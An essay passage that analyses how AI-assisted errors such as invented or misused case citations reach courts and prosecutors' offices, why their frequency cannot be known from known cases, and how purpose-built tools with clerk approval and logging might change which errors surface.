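These cases prove that AI errors can pass through chambers and prosecutors' offices, but they can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many rulings and filings AI helped to write or how many errors went unnoticed. Ten known failures in a court system could come from 10,000 AI-assisted rulings, if 0.2% contained a serious error and outsiders noticed half of those errors. They could also come from 1,000 rulings, if 10% contained a serious error and outsiders noticed one in ten. The error rate is fifty times higher in the second scenario.

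A rise in Charlotin's count is just as ambiguous, since lawyers could be using AI more, the tools could have got worse, or opponents could have learned to search for every citation. An office that detects more errors would also look worse than one where nobody checks. All three cases are American and involved opponents with lawyers, so they are weak evidence about courts where fewer documents are public or parties often represent themselves.

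Most of the known errors are the kind that's easiest to prove. A lawyer with a database can show in a minute or two that a case doesn't exist. Showing that a real case doesn't support the claim, as with three of the citations in Kjoller's case, requires reading it. It is harder still to prove that a draft gives too little weight to a witness, because the judge can reply that this was a matter of judgment. Even invented citations aren't always discovered quickly, as in the Cousins case.

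An appeal court may not know that anyone used AI in a case if the AI's work contains no obvious false statement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) describes a Texas trial judge who told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI to help with parts of an election-law case. When the Fifth Circuit ruled on an appeal in one of his election-law cases, it wrote that it was uncertain whether this was the case he had meant.

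Perplexity and ChatGPT are also general-purpose products, and nobody had built an approval step around them for these courts. Someone copied or adapted their output into a document, and the ordinary office procedure was supposed to catch mistakes. The cases are therefore poor evidence about systems like the Turin proposal, where a clerk would have to accept or reject each suggestion and the software would log the choice. The Default Assistant used in the Stanford trial discards any quotation it can't find in the case file, which would have removed much of what Lichtman complained about.

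Such systems would remove the most conspicuous errors, but they would not necessarily fail less often overall. Conspicuous errors are also the ones that prompt opponents, journalists and appeal courts to look more closely, so a court that moved its staff from ChatGPT to a purpose-built tool could expect fewer embarrassing headlines even if its decisions were no better.
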